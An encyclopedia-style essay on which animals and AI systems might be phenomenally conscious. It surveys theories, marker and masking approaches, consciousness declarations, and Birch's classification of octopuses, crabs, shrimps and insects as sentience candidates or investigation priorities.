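# The distribution question: which animals and AI systems are conscious

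## What does the distribution question ask, and does it have an answer?

The distribution question is which beings other than humans have conscious experience. Philosophers first asked it about animals, and researchers now ask it about fishes, crabs, insects and artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The philosopher Colin Allen named it in 2000, in an early edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Animal Consciousness*, and worded it as "Can we know which animals beside humans are conscious?" He also posed a second question, the phenomenological one: can we know what, if anything, the experiences of animals are like?

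Bats and bees illustrate the difference between the phenomenological question, which asks what an animal's experience is like, and the distribution question, which asks whether it has any. In "What is it like to be a bat?" (1974), Thomas Nagel took for granted that being a bat is like something and doubted that science could ever tell us what. Few readers doubt that bats are conscious, since they are mammals, but it is hard to imagine what echolocation is like. Jonathan Birch (2020), in *The search for invertebrate consciousness*, treats the bee as the reverse case. Humans can imagine seeing and smelling well enough, but a bee has about one million neurons to our hundred billion, organised very differently, and researchers seriously disagree about whether being a bee is like anything.

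Leonard Dung (2022), in *Does illusionism imply skepticism of animal consciousness?*, words the distribution question more broadly: which kinds of beings possess phenomenal consciousness? Dung wants "being" to cover as much as possible, including plants, photodiodes and electrons, all of which some people think are conscious. This definition also includes machines. Dung's question is about which beings are conscious, whereas Allen's was about what we can know. Someone could therefore hold that crabs either have experiences or lack them, but have no hope of finding out which. The word "kinds" also raises a practical difficulty, because conclusive evidence about bees would not settle the question for all insects, but nobody can test every insect species separately. Researchers therefore have to pick some level in between.

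### What "conscious" means

Animals are uncontroversially conscious in the sense that they wake and sleep, and in the sense that they perceive and respond to their surroundings. The dispute is about phenomenal consciousness, which means having subjective experience, so that there is "something it's like" to be the creature. Eric Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Borderline consciousness*, prefers to define it by example. When you pinch the skin on the back of your hand, you feel mild pain, and when you look around, you have visual sensations. These states share an obvious property, which the fine adjustments that keep you upright as you walk seem to lack. That property is phenomenal consciousness, and "conscious" means phenomenally conscious from here on.

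The philosopher Ned Block introduced the term access consciousness for the availability of information within a system for reasoning, report and the control of action. Access consciousness differs from phenomenal consciousness, but one may still be evidence of the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares them to fever and influenza, since you can have either without the other, but a fever is still a reason to suspect flu. Some writers use sentience to mean phenomenal consciousness as a whole, but in its narrower common use it is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure and pain. A creature that experienced colours but had no good or bad feelings would be conscious without being sentient in this narrower sense.

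Researchers have no agreed theory of consciousness, and the leading candidates have very different implications for which animals and AI systems are conscious. On global workspace theory, a mental content becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many systems at once, including those for planning, memory and speech. On higher-order theories, a state is conscious only if the creature is in some way aware of being in it. Strict versions of these theories limit consciousness to humans and perhaps a few other primates. Recurrent processing theory ties consciousness to feedback loops in the sensory areas of the brain. According to the 2009 edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Block thought these loops were the best candidate in both humans and monkeys. Integrated information theory equates consciousness with the degree to which a system's parts act on one another as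 a single whole, so its proponents, as Dung notes, grant a little of it even to bacteria and photodiodes. The dispute that matters most for AI is whether consciousness depends on what a system is made of. Computational functionalists think that running the right computations is enough, whatever the material, while their opponents think that consciousness requires biology.

### Other people and other animals

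Nobody can observe another person's experience, so we need some other reason to believe that other people have any. An old argument relies on analogy. My wincing goes with pain, so yours probably does too. Sean Allen-Hermanson's *Animal Consciousness* sets out the standard objections: the argument generalises from a single case, nobody can check its conclusion independently, and it is biased against creatures that feel things but don't resemble us much.

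Inference to the best explanation is a better argument for other minds. We believe in genes and dinosaurs because of what they explain, and we can believe that other people have minds for the same reason. People describe their experiences in fine detail, compare them with other people's, and have facial expressions that match what they report. The hypothesis that they have experiences much like ours, with similar causes and effects, explains all this. The rival hypothesis, which comes up only in philosophical discussion, is that everyone else is a "philosophical zombie", a being that behaves normally and feels nothing. All the talk about experience would then be an inexplicable mass delusion.

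Animals cannot describe their experiences to us. Researchers have tried to teach human-like languages to apes, and have done some language-related work with parrots and dolphins, but no animal has learned to converse well enough to settle whether it is conscious. This work does not help with bees anyway. The remaining evidence is behaviour, anatomy and evolutionary descent, and unconscious processes might explain what a bee does. Block saw a further difficulty with beings whose internal states play all the same causal roles as ours in a quite different physical medium. Block argued that because our evidence starts from the human case, we have no idea what would count as grounds for calling such a being conscious. This bears directly on machines, although Allen-Hermanson cautions that Block's doubt rests on intuitions that others may not share.

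### The argument from privacy

One argument would end the inquiry if it were sound. According to this argument, science cannot study consciousness because experience is private and science deals with what any observer can check.

As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, this argument at best supports scepticism about the phenomenological question. We may be unable to know what a bat's experience is like and still have evidence that the bat has experience. To extend the argument to the distribution question, the sceptic must add the premise that consciousness explains no behaviour except speech. The premise is needed because, if pain helps to explain why an animal guards a wound, the guarding is evidence of pain, however private the pain may be.

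The extra premise is hard to defend. In 1874 the biologist T. H. Huxley argued for a stronger claim, that consciousness has no effect on behaviour at all. He cited frogs that kept making much the same reflex movements with the spinal cord cut or large parts of the brain missing. But his view doesn't help a sceptic who trusts only human testimony, because if consciousness causes nothing, it doesn't cause our reports of it either. William James replied in 1890 that burning hurts and breathing does not, and that this fit between feelings and bodily needs looks like a product of natural selection, which can only favour traits that have effects. A sceptic who accepts only speech as evidence has to explain why a trait so well fitted to bodily needs would affect speech and nothing else.

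A more modest scepticism, about particular behaviours, is still defensible. The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux argues that much of what we call a fear response, in people as in other mammals, comes from a "defensive survival circuit" separate from the mechanisms of conscious experience. If he is right, freezing or fleeing is poor evidence of felt fear. Other behaviours might still serve as markers, which are observable traits that raise the probability of consciousness without proving it.

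### Whether there is always a fact to find

Everything so far assumes that a bee either has experiences or does not, which Schwitzgebel doubts. There are four options: nothing is conscious, everything is, a sharp line separates conscious systems from the rest, or consciousness is vague, with cases in between. The first two are hard to believe. Schwitzgebel argues against a sharp line on the grounds that almost every scientific theory bases consciousness on something that comes in degrees, such as how widely a brain shares information or how flexibly an animal learns. Nobody goes bald by losing one particular hair, and there is no more reason to expect that one species of toad is just barely conscious while a nearly identical species falls just short.

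In Schwitzgebel's borderline cases, it is neither true nor false that the creature has any experience at all. This differs from having an experience with hazy contents, such as seeing an indistinct shape at dusk, which is definitely like something. Many philosophers find borderline cases inconceivable, but Schwitzgebel answers that they set the wrong standard for conceiving them. AI systems could also provide such cases. In *Disunity and Indeterminacy in Artificial Consciousness (and Maybe in Human Consciousness Too)*, Schwitzgebel observes that an engineer could build a workspace whose contents reach some downstream processes and not others, with no clear point at which broadcast becomes global.

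The philosopher Peter Carruthers draws the more radical conclusion from the same graded facts that there is no fact of the matter about consciousness in animals in general, including monkeys and cats. *The Negative Semantic Argument* (The Brains Blog, 2020) begins with the claim that phenomenal consciousness is nothing more than globally broadcast content. In humans, broadcast is all-or-nothing, because neural activity either crosses a threshold and "ignites" or doesn't. In other species, the systems that receive the broadcast resemble ours to varying degrees and in different respects. Yet Carruthers thinks it makes no sense to call a mental state conscious to some degree. And because we form the concept of consciousness by attending to our own states, nothing in the concept determines how much resemblance is enough, so we could only stipulate a boundary, not discover one.

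*The Positive Semantic Argument*, a companion piece on The Brains Blog, reaches the same conclusion by a different argument. Suppose someone says of a district, "This is the sort of neighbourhood where we should live", without being able to say why. Whether another district is of that sort depends on what the same person would judge on seeing it. Similarly, to ask whether a monkey has a state like *this* one of mine is to ask what I would judge if my dispositions to judge were part of the monkey's mind. But a monkey with those dispositions would have a different mind from the one we asked about. The same goes for human infants. Carruthers thinks we lose nothing by accepting this, since once we know how a creature's mind works there is no further property to discover. According to Jonathan Simon's review of his 2019 book *Human and Animal Minds*, Carruthers also holds that consciousness is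 not what matters morally, so on his view accepting this changes nothing morally either.

Black, in *The global workspace theory, the phenomenal concept strategy* (2020), objects that Carruthers's argument proves too much, because the same reasoning would abolish the facts about human consciousness. Birch, in *Global workspace theory and animal consciousness* (2020), objects to a double standard in which Carruthers lets science overturn our intuition that there is always a fact about who is conscious, but not our intuition that consciousness has no degrees. Birch adds that consciousness may depend on a core broadcast mechanism that some animals share with us, in which case there would be much to discover about which animals are conscious. The double-standard objection looks more damaging than Black's, because one can accept all the graded facts, give up the sharp boundary between conscious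 and non-conscious instead, and still say with Schwitzgebel that some animals are definitely conscious and some things definitely are not.

Illusionism seems to threaten the question even more directly. Illusionists such as Keith Frankish hold that phenomenal consciousness does not exist, even in humans, and that introspection misrepresents certain brain states as having it. The answer to the distribution question would then simply be that no animal or AI system is phenomenally conscious.

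Dung replies that nobody needs to ask the question this answers. People want to know which beings are conscious largely because they want to know how to treat them. If illusionism is true, agony is still bad, and it must be bad because of the states that introspection misdescribes. Dung, following Frankish, calls the properties of such states quasi-phenomenal. Someone whose foot hurts judges, roughly, that whatever this is, it is really bad, and that judgement applies to the pain whatever pain turns out to be. The question worth asking is then which beings have quasi-phenomenal properties, and illusionism leaves that open. An illusionist can resist by denying that such properties have any value, but then has trouble explaining why torture is so terrible.

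The encyclopedia concludes that the research would continue largely unchanged under new labels. Dung is a little more cautious. Quasi-phenomenal properties may well be a mixed collection that comes in degrees, in which case nearly every animal might have some of them. Or they may depend on a single mechanism that many animals lack. Researchers would still need to do the laboratory work either way, but the question may not have a simple yes or no answer.

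### Where researchers agree

Groups of scientists have twice tried to record what they agree on. On 7 July 2012, participants at a conference in Cambridge signed *The Cambridge Declaration on Consciousness* (2012), which Philip Low wrote and Jaak Panksepp, Christof Koch and others edited. The signers declared that "humans are not unique in possessing the neurological substrates that generate consciousness", and that all mammals and birds have them too, as do many other creatures, including octopuses. They also denied that an animal needs a neocortex, the layered outer part of the mammalian brain, to have emotional states. The wording presumes that we know which neural structures generate consciousness, but proponents of rival theories disagree about this.

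The second statement distinguishes levels of confidence more carefully. Kristin Andrews, in *New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness*, writes that she, Birch and Jeff Sebo worked out the text with 39 scholars, and that they chose a declaration because a review article would have represented only its authors' views. They published it in April 2024. It states that there is "strong scientific support" for consciousness in other mammals and in birds, and "at least a realistic possibility" of consciousness in all other vertebrates and many invertebrates, including at least octopuses and their relatives, crabs and their relatives, and insects. It adds that it is irresponsible to ignore such a possibility in decisions that affect the animal, an idea that Birch includes in his concept of a sentience candidate. Andrews stresses that the signers did not conclude that insects are conscious. Quanta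 Magazine's *Insects and Other Animals Have Consciousness, Experts Declare* (2024) describes some of the evidence they cited, including bees that rolled small wooden balls about with no reward and no evident link to mating or survival, apparently for fun.

By November 2024 the declaration had 480 signers, according to the neuroscientist Hakwan Lau, who criticises it in The Transmitter's *Premature declarations on animal consciousness hinder progress*. Lau argues that the declaration is about phenomenal consciousness, while the evidence concerns learning, memory, problem-solving and other flexible behaviour, which can occur without it. People with blindsight, a condition that follows damage to the visual cortex, report seeing nothing in part of their visual field, but they can still guess what is there, steer around obstacles and learn to react to threats. Plants and even decapitated insects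 show some signs of learning. Lau does not deny that mammals and birds are conscious, and would like to believe that they probably are. But Lau objects that "strong" support implies a reliable measure, which nobody has, and warns that overclaiming will make the field lose its credibility.

Lau also asks how there can be "wide agreement" when LeDoux doubts consciousness even in rodents. This objection is weaker than it looks because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, LeDoux and colleagues had already allowed in 2023 that other mammals plausibly have the simplest of the forms of consciousness he distinguishes. The point about blindsight is more serious. Birch replies, as Lau reports, that phenomenal consciousness and the kind that supports flexible behaviour may be the same thing, or closely related, even though the concepts differ. Blindsight shows that some flexible behaviour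 can occur without any experience the person can report, but not that all of it can. Experiments on people who can report what they see are a way to find out which kinds require such experience.

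## How can consciousness be detected in an animal that cannot report it?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares markers of consciousness to the outward signs, such as shine and malleability, that people used to identify gold long before they knew about atoms. Those signs sometimes misled them, and only later study of the samples revealed which were gold and what gold is. Similarly, even a long list of markers does not guarantee that an animal is conscious. But researchers can use markers to find animals that may be conscious, then study the brain mechanisms that produce the markers and work towards a theory.

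The comparison fails in one respect, because researchers disagree about which markers other than verbal report to start with. People sympathetic to global workspace theory look for attention, working memory and the ability to combine information across the senses. Supporters of integrated information theory doubt that such abilities are relevant and look at the system's structure instead. Researchers also disagree about what consciousness is for. Recent suggestions include forming justified beliefs, controlling a complicated body and giving an animal a sense of self.

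How much theory, then, should a researcher accept before looking at animals? Birch sorts the possible answers into theory-heavy, theory-neutral and theory-light approaches.

### Beginning with a theory of human consciousness

Daniel Dennett recommended the theory-heavy approach in 1995, which is to work out a theory of human consciousness and then see which animals have the features it describes. Global workspace theory looks like a good candidate because it has solid experimental support. Researchers flash an image and quickly follow it with another that masks it, so that people only sometimes report seeing the first image. They then compare brain activity when people report seeing it with brain activity when they don't. But everyone in these experiments has a full human workspace and can talk. On a cautious reading, the theory implies only that a workspace like theirs is enough for consciousness,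 so we can't use it to infer whether bees are conscious.

On a more ambitious reading, any animal with a global workspace is conscious. But the human workspace broadcasts information to many systems, including speech, and the theory doesn't specify which of these an insect would need. Requiring all of them would exclude every other animal, while accepting any kind of broadcast would include very simple robots. We would already need to know which animals are conscious to choose the right standard between these extremes. *Honeybee Sentience* (2025) interprets the theory broadly and treats the mushroom bodies, regions of the insect brain that combine sight and smell, as functioning as a workspace. They may well help bees make flexible decisions, but it is disputed whether that is enough to count as a workspace.

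Bjorn Merker's less demanding theory is easier to apply to other animals, but the human evidence for it is weaker. Merker locates the basis of consciousness in the midbrain, which evolved long before the cortex, and in 2016 Andrew Barron and Colin Klein argued that insects have structures that perform the same function. Merker's human evidence came largely from children born with severe damage to the cortex, whose carers described them as recognising people and responding to them with emotion. These children cannot report their experiences, and they retain varying amounts of cortex. Blindsight is also hard for the theory to explain, because people with the condition say they cannot see things they respond to, even though their midbrain is intact. Birch calls the general problem the dilemma of demandingness: conditions for consciousness with good human evidence are too strict to apply to other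 animals, and conditions loose enough to apply have poor human evidence.

De Weerd (2024), in *A credence-based theory-heavy approach to non-human consciousness*, replies that this is a problem only if we expect a theory to give a definite yes or no. A workspace theorist could write down several versions of the theory, from one that requires only brain-wide information sharing to one that requires the full workspace found in humans, and derive markers from each. Finding a marker in an animal would then raise the probability that it is conscious. I think de Weerd is right that a theory can be useful without settling whether an animal is conscious. But someone still has to decide how much each marker should count, which de Weerd lists as a remaining problem, along with the lack of agreement on which theory to use.

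### Doing without a theory

Michael Tye tried to avoid theory in his 2016 book *Tense Bees and Shell-Shocked Crabs*. His rule is "same effect, same cause". If people respond to a harmful stimulus in a certain way because it hurts, and a crab responds in the same way, we may infer that the stimulus hurts the crab too, unless we have reason to think the crab's behaviour has a different cause. Tye calls such a reason a defeater.

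The rule needs defeaters because without them we would infer consciousness from far too little evidence. People learn to avoid things that have harmed them, and so does *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm one millimetre long with 302 neurons. Even a rat's spinal cord can learn avoidance after researchers disconnect it from the brain. Birch doesn't rule out consciousness in either case, but he thinks inferring it from the learning alone would be credulous.

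Tye denies that the lack of a cortex is a defeater, citing the same children as Merker. He also denies that the very different layout of an arthropod's brain is a defeater, but he would need a theory of which differences matter to justify that claim. Even judging that two behaviours are relevantly similar depends on some view of which similarities count. Birch suspects that the lists of pain markers common in animal welfare research also contain hidden theoretical assumptions about what conscious pain is for.

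### The facilitation hypothesis and the masking test

Birch's theory-light approach assumes only that, all else being equal, consciously perceiving a stimulus aids a cluster of cognitive abilities with respect to that stimulus. He calls this the facilitation hypothesis. Workspace, midbrain and higher-order theorists can all accept it while disagreeing about why it is true. But it rules out the views that conscious perception makes no difference to cognition and that it helps only with verbal report.

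The test begins with people, because researchers need to know which abilities belong in the cluster. Birch suggests three:

- **Trace conditioning.** A tone sounds, and a puff of air hits the eye about a second later. Robert Clark and Larry Squire found that people learned to blink at the right moment only if they were aware of how the tone and the puff were related. Distracted people could still learn when the two overlapped in time, which is called delay conditioning.
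- **Rapid reversal learning.** Eoin Travers, Chris Frith and Nicholas Shea showed people arrowheads before a target appeared on one side of a screen. Masked arrowheads still nudged people's responses, but only people who consciously saw the arrowheads learned within 100 trials where the target tended to appear, and adjusted when the experimenters reversed the pattern.
- **Cross-modal learning**, which means linking information from different senses. The evidence here is shakier. In one experiment, lip movements stopped affecting the speech sounds that people heard once the experimenters hid the lips from awareness. But another team reported that people can learn to associate sounds and images that they perceive only unconsciously.

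This list could change. Some researchers think unconscious processing is limited to automatic, well-practised, reflex-like responses, while others think it can do much more, and they also disagree about how to suppress and measure awareness (Stockart, Schreiber and colleagues, 2024). Some even hold that all associative learning in humans requires awareness. Birch points out that if they are right, trace conditioning would still belong on the list. But delay conditioning would too, and the test would lose its main example of an ability that should survive masking.

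The next step is to look for the whole cluster in one kind of animal, since a critic can easily say that the animal manages any single ability unconsciously. Bees have some of the cluster. Honey bees can associate an odour with sugar that arrives about five seconds later, but there is no evidence that they learn the length of the gap, which is the part linked to awareness in humans. Bumble bees can time intervals. When a second helping of sugar came 6, 12 or 36 seconds after the first, they waited longer before trying for it if the interval was longer. Bees reverse learned associations in well under 100 trials. Bumble bees that learned to associate a cross-shaped pattern of scent with a reward later preferred visual patterns shaped like a cross. This evidence is weakened by coming partly from honey bees and partly from bumble bees. *The exploration of consciousness in insects* (2025) recommends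 gathering the lines of evidence in a single species, and adds that none of them demonstrates consciousness by itself.

The last step is masking, by which Birch means any procedure that might stop an animal from perceiving a stimulus consciously, including distraction. If the same mask stops trace conditioning, rapid reversal learning and cross-modal learning in a bee, but leaves delay conditioning and other simple learning intact, the bee shows the pattern we would expect from a human.

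Because a bee can't report what it saw, researchers need another way to tell whether the mask worked. Birch argues that if several abilities vanish together while simpler ones remain, that is evidence both that the lost abilities involve consciousness and that the mask removed it. The evidence would be stronger if those abilities were also present or absent together across the animal kingdom. In 2020 Birch found no masking data for bees and took no position on whether they are conscious.

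### A masking experiment with monkeys

Ben-Haim, Dal Monte and colleagues (2021) tried something similar with monkeys. *Disentangling perceptual awareness from nonconscious processing in rhesus monkeys* reports seven experiments, some on people and some on rhesus macaques, with 145 people and four monkeys in total.

In the main task, the subject looked at the centre of a screen, a star flashed on one side, and a target then appeared on the opposite side. The star always predicted the target's location, but to use it the subject had to learn to look away from it. The star was shown for either 250 milliseconds, which most people notice, or 17 or 33 milliseconds, which people report not seeing. In a baseline condition, stars appeared on both sides and so did not predict where the target would appear.

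People and monkeys both learned the rule with the long cue and found the target faster than at baseline, but with the brief cue both were slower. The brief star had drawn their attention to the wrong side, so they must have processed it, but they had not learned to use it.

Ben-Haim and colleagues' conference summary, *Unfolding Conscious Awareness from Non-Conscious Perception in Non-Human Animals*, describes another version in which subjects looked for a reward in one of two treasure chests. A star marked the wrong chest. Thirty-six people easily learned to choose the other one when they could see the star, but did worse than chance when it flashed too briefly to notice (P = 0.021). Monkeys also learned to choose the other chest when they could see the star, but on brief-cue trials they chose correctly 43.5% of the time and did not improve over hundreds of trials. A monkey that missed the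 star altogether would be right about half the time, and the probability of scoring this far from half by luck was 0.00018.

A star shown for 250 milliseconds might be easier to learn from because it is a stronger stimulus, rather than because it is more visible. Crump and Birch describe two checks on this explanation in *Separating conscious and unconscious perception in animals*. In the first, the experimenters told some people about the brief cues partway through. Many of them then began to see the cues and did nearly as well as with long ones, although the signal was no stronger. In the second, people knew the rule from the start and had nothing to learn, but they still did well only when they reported seeing the cue.

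Both checks used people because researchers cannot explain the rule to a monkey. Crump and Birch accept the inference from humans to macaques because the brains are so similar, but that similarity already made it very likely that macaques are conscious. The same inference would not work for bees. Crump and Birch suggest varying the length of the cue continuously and looking for a sudden jump in performance, for example at 50 milliseconds. If the jump came at the same point in many different tasks, such as trace conditioning and reversal learning, signal strength would become a much less plausible explanation.

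### Could the animal do it all unconsciously?

Some scientists think the monkey results are weak evidence of consciousness. In *Animal consciousness: Should a new behavioral correlate in monkeys persuade agnostics?* (2021), Robert Hampton calls the experiments clever and well conducted, but questions why looking away from a star would require consciousness when people can learn complex motor skills and the rules of an artificial grammar without it. Until a theory explains why, Hampton thinks, the monkeys' success doesn't oblige us to call them conscious. He also disputes the label "double dissociation", which normally requires two manipulations with complementary effects on two outcomes, because the experimenters varied only the length of the cue, in one kind of task.

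Gutfreund (2024), in *Neuroscience of animal consciousness*, goes further and argues that the inference is circular. The experiment shows only that an animal responds like a human, not whether it also feels what a human feels, which is what we wanted to know. He also offers an explanation that doesn't involve feelings. A noticeable stimulus enters working memory, which can then override the reflex to look at it, while a faint stimulus never enters working memory. He thinks no experiment could solve the problem.

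This explanation might also cover Birch's whole cluster. If working memory supports trace conditioning, reversal learning and cross-modal learning, a mask that keeps a stimulus out of working memory would disrupt all three, whether or not the animal feels anything. Birch replies that a critic who rejects even a full cluster with the right masking pattern is objecting to using cognitive science to study consciousness, in humans as much as in animals.

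I think Birch's reply only partly succeeds. In humans, the working-memory explanation doesn't compete with consciousness, because people report awareness in just the cases where the stimulus gets through. That gives us some reason to expect the same in an animal with the same pattern, but the reason is weaker for a bee than for a monkey. A bee's brain is so different from ours that its working memory might function without whatever makes ours conscious. A successful masking test should make us more confident that bees are conscious, but it wouldn't rule out Gutfreund's alternative.

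### Two proposals that assume more

Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka specify in advance which abilities matter, whereas Birch leaves that to future experiments. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, their marker is unlimited associative learning, a package of four abilities: learning about new combinations of stimuli, such as a sight paired with a smell; building long, open-ended chains of associations; learning across a gap in time, as in trace conditioning; and changing the value of something already learned, so that a former reward becomes something to avoid. They claim that this package is a compelling sign of consciousness in an animal with a nervous system, but not that a machine could never do all this unconsciously.

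Todd Feinberg and Jon Mallatt use separate criteria for two kinds of experience. They infer that an animal experiences a unified image of its surroundings if its brain has point-by-point maps of the world from several senses and these maps converge. They infer that it has good and bad feelings if it can learn in complex ways to approach what is helpful and avoid what is harmful.

Both proposals pick out the same three lineages, namely vertebrates, arthropods such as insects and crabs, and cephalopods such as octopuses. Both also treat sophisticated learning as a sign of consciousness, so they rely on some of the same evidence, and their agreement is weaker support than it would be if they were independent. Their extra commitments make it easier to decide what to test but give critics more to reject. Nicholas Humphrey, for example, links consciousness to warm-bloodedness and thinks it is probably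 limited to mammals and birds.

### Klein and Barron on mechanism

In *Are animals and AI conscious?*, Klein and Barron argue that we should look for consciousness in how a system works rather than in what it does, because how it works is more informative. In *Phenomenal interface theory* (2025), they develop this idea into a theory of the simplest kind of consciousness, with insects as their main example.

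Klein and Barron start with a foraging bee, which has to find nectar and pollen, save enough energy to get home and avoid predators. The value of each action depends on how hungry she is and what the colony lacks, and the reward may come only after a long flight back. They suggest that the brain gives each possible action a set of expected values, one for each need, instead of a single score. To do this, it has to combine what the senses detect, the state of the body and what the animal has learned. They call the system that does this a phenomenal interface.

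In the insect brain, the central complex corrects for the animal's own movement, so that a turn of the body isn't mistaken for movement of the world, and keeps the animal on course towards a goal. The mushroom bodies attach learned values to things, and other circuits adjust those values to the insect's condition, so that the smell of food attracts it only when it is hungry. According to Klein and Barron, the insect therefore represents the world from its own position and in relation to its own needs, and they think this is what a minimal subjective perspective consists of.

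Klein and Barron also use the theory to exclude some organisms. They see no sign that *C. elegans* converts its drives into a common framework. The worm responds less to food after eating, but its drives mostly run in parallel and inhibit one another. Klein and Barron think slime moulds and pea plants probably fall short as well.

Klein and Barron acknowledge that their argument assumes that activity in certain kinds of brain structure is enough for consciousness. They then try to describe what those structures do. The geneticist Thomas Hunt Morgan similarly explained how genes are linked on chromosomes before anyone knew how chromosomes carry heredity. But Morgan could check his assumption against breeding results, whereas Klein and Barron still rely on the disputed case for consciousness without a cortex. They also have not identified the exact computation. Birch rejects their earlier claim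 that behaviour alone could never separate conscious animals from unconscious ones. He thinks behaviour that reveals the right cluster of abilities, with the right response to masking, is good evidence of consciousness even if we know little about the mechanism.

### Should we assume that all animals are conscious?

Kristin Andrews (2024) argues in *All animals are conscious* that we should stop using markers to decide which animals are conscious. She bases her argument on the worm *C. elegans*, which shows enough markers to raise our confidence that it is conscious, although many people presume that it isn't. We can accept that the worm is conscious, reject the particular markers it shows, or, as Andrews does, give up on markers as a way to answer the distribution question.

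Andrews objects to the marker method partly because it has no negative markers, meaning traits that count against consciousness, according to Faunalytics' *What If We Assumed That All Animals Are Conscious?*. Researchers keep finding new positive markers and tend to downgrade old ones instead of discarding them, so any animal will eventually have some. Andrews thinks we need a secure theory of consciousness to know which animals are conscious, and that we would get one sooner if scientists assumed that all animals are conscious and studied how they are conscious. Her proposal revives an approach taken by the psychologist Margaret Floy Washburn, who wrote in 1908 that nobody can prove that even the simplest living things lack consciousness, and went on to discuss what an amoeba might experience.

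Andrews means this as a working assumption and allows that further study might show that some species aren't conscious. Mike Dacey argues that scientists should not treat either hypothesis as the default. Birch's approach and Klein and Barron's theory also offer ways to avoid Andrews's conclusion about the worm. On Birch's approach, simple avoidance learning counts as a marker only if consciousness aids it in humans. If it doesn't, researchers have a good reason to reject that marker and can still keep the method. Klein and Barron can exclude the worm because of how its nervous system works, but only if their theory is right.

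Anyone who starts from Andrews's assumption would also have difficulty discovering that a species is not conscious. Andrews hopes that scientists will look for differences between conscious and unconscious behaviour in the animals they study. They would need experiments that separate the two within a single animal, as Ben-Haim and colleagues tried to do with monkeys, and they would still have to answer Gutfreund's objection.

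## Which animals and AI systems are candidates for sentience?

Governments have to decide how people may slaughter crabs or farm insects long before anyone settles the arguments over masking and mechanism. In *The Edge of Sentience*, Birch (2024) therefore asks whether an animal or AI system is a sentience candidate, an investigation priority or neither, rather than whether it is sentient. He uses "sentience" in the narrow sense of being able to have good or bad feelings.

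For a being to be a sentience candidate, the evidence must imply a realistic possibility of sentience that we would be irresponsible to ignore when making policies that affect it. The evidence must also be rich enough for us to identify risks to the being's welfare and to design and assess precautions. An investigation priority is a being that falls short of this standard but could plausibly meet it after further research, and that human activity affects in ways that might call for precautions if it were a candidate.

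Whether an animal or AI system is a candidate for sentience is partly an ethical judgement, because no experiment can show when ignoring the possibility of sentience becomes irresponsible. If crabs are candidates, anyone who puts them at risk of suffering has to consider which precautions would be proportionate, even though crabs may not be sentient. Birch would give that question to citizens' panels.

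### Octopuses, crabs and shrimps

Birch counts all adult vertebrates as candidates. For octopuses, crabs and their relatives, he relies on a review he led for the UK government in 2021, which covered more than 300 studies. His team used eight criteria, including receptors for harmful stimuli, brain regions that combine information, flexible protection of wounds, and the ability to weigh the risk of harm against a reward. They recorded how confident they were that each group of animals met each criterion.

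Octopuses met at least seven of the eight criteria with high confidence. In one experiment, Robyn Crook injected pygmy octopuses with acetic acid and kept them in a chamber with patterned walls. They scraped at the injected skin and afterwards avoided that chamber, even if they had liked it before. They came to prefer a chamber where Crook had given them a local anaesthetic, which also stopped the scraping. These changes in preference suggest that an octopus's brain rates places by what happened there, since merely associating the pattern with the acid should have made the octopuses scrape when they saw it.

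Squid and cuttlefish are also candidates, and so are crabs, lobsters, crayfish and some shrimps. But Birch leaves out the suborder that includes the penaeid shrimps. One of these, the whiteleg shrimp, often sold as "king prawn", is the most commercially important farmed shrimp in the world.

Penaeid shrimps are a hard case for the definitions. The team was highly confident that these shrimps have receptors for harmful stimuli, but had low or very low confidence on most other criteria. Low confidence means that the evidence is thin or evenly balanced, not that the trait is probably absent. Nicholas Strausfeld and colleagues had stained the brains of many crustaceans to find the regions that support learning and memory. Whiteleg shrimps had these regions, but they were shrunken and poorly differentiated. The regions may have lost their function, or may be small because the shrimp relies less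 on smell than its relatives do.

Birch does not call penaeid shrimps sentience candidates, because nobody could design sensible precautions for them on this evidence. They easily qualify as investigation priorities, because hardly anyone has looked for sentience in them, their close relatives are already candidates, and people farm them on a huge scale. The UK government, however, wanted to draw a single line in its Sentience Bill. Birch's team recommended protecting all decapods, the order that includes crabs, lobsters and shrimps, because few officials could tell the suborders apart, and the government agreed.

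### Insects and other small animals

Entomologists long doubted that insects feel pain because insects behave normally after severe injuries. One team described a locust that kept feeding while a mantis ate it. Birch replies that local nerve centres may control the response to such injuries while the brain still registers other things, such as heat, as bad. Matilda Gibbons and colleagues offered bumblebees sugar solution on heated pads, and the bees tolerated hotter pads when they expected a sweeter solution.

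Fruit flies have passed something close to the masking test that Birch proposed in 2020. In 2022, Dhruv Grover and colleagues showed that flies can learn to connect a visual stimulus with an event that follows after a gap. This learning used different neural mechanisms from learning without a gap, and distraction disrupted it, as it does in people. There is still no evidence that flies time their responses to the gap, just as there was none for honey bees.

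Although most of this evidence comes from bees and fruit flies, Birch counts all adult insects as candidates because they all have a central complex, the brain structure that Klein and Barron compare to the vertebrate midbrain. This structure has changed little in 500 million years. We already treat sharks and lampreys as candidates because they share midbrain mechanisms with a few better-studied vertebrates, and he thinks a stricter rule for insects would be a double standard.

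This is the most contestable step in Birch's treatment of animals. It assumes that sentience might depend on the general kind of computation a brain performs and not on the details of how it does so. Birch admits that someone could also be consistent by demoting sharks, lampreys and most insects together to investigation priorities. The choice matters a great deal because scientists know of about a million insect species, compared with some 45,000 vertebrate species.

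Insect larvae are only priorities, since their central complex is not fully developed. This matters because insect farms mostly raise larvae and kill them before they become adults. Spiders, gastropods (snails and slugs) and nematode worms are priorities too, for somewhat different reasons:

- **Spiders** of the genus *Portia* look over two walkways to their prey and choose the one without a gap, even if it is longer. They may be imagining the routes in advance. Louise Barrett thinks they could manage with a few simple rules for scanning horizontal lines, although *Portia*'s preference for the shorter of two unbroken paths is hard to explain that way.
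- **Gastropods** learn to repeat behaviour that brings a reward, but Björn Brembs and colleagues found the same kind of learning in single neurons taken from a sea slug. Researchers have not systematically tested gastropods for anything more demanding.
- **Nematodes** such as *C. elegans* will cross a surface that dries them out to reach an attractive smell, but only if they are hungry enough.

The worm's behaviour looks like that of a hermit crab, which puts up with stronger electric shocks before it leaves a better shell. But in the worm, hunger seems to dampen the threat-detecting neuron through a single connection. The crab has to represent how good its shell is and weigh that against the shock. Birch counts a trade-off as a marker only when the animal represents and weighs its options.

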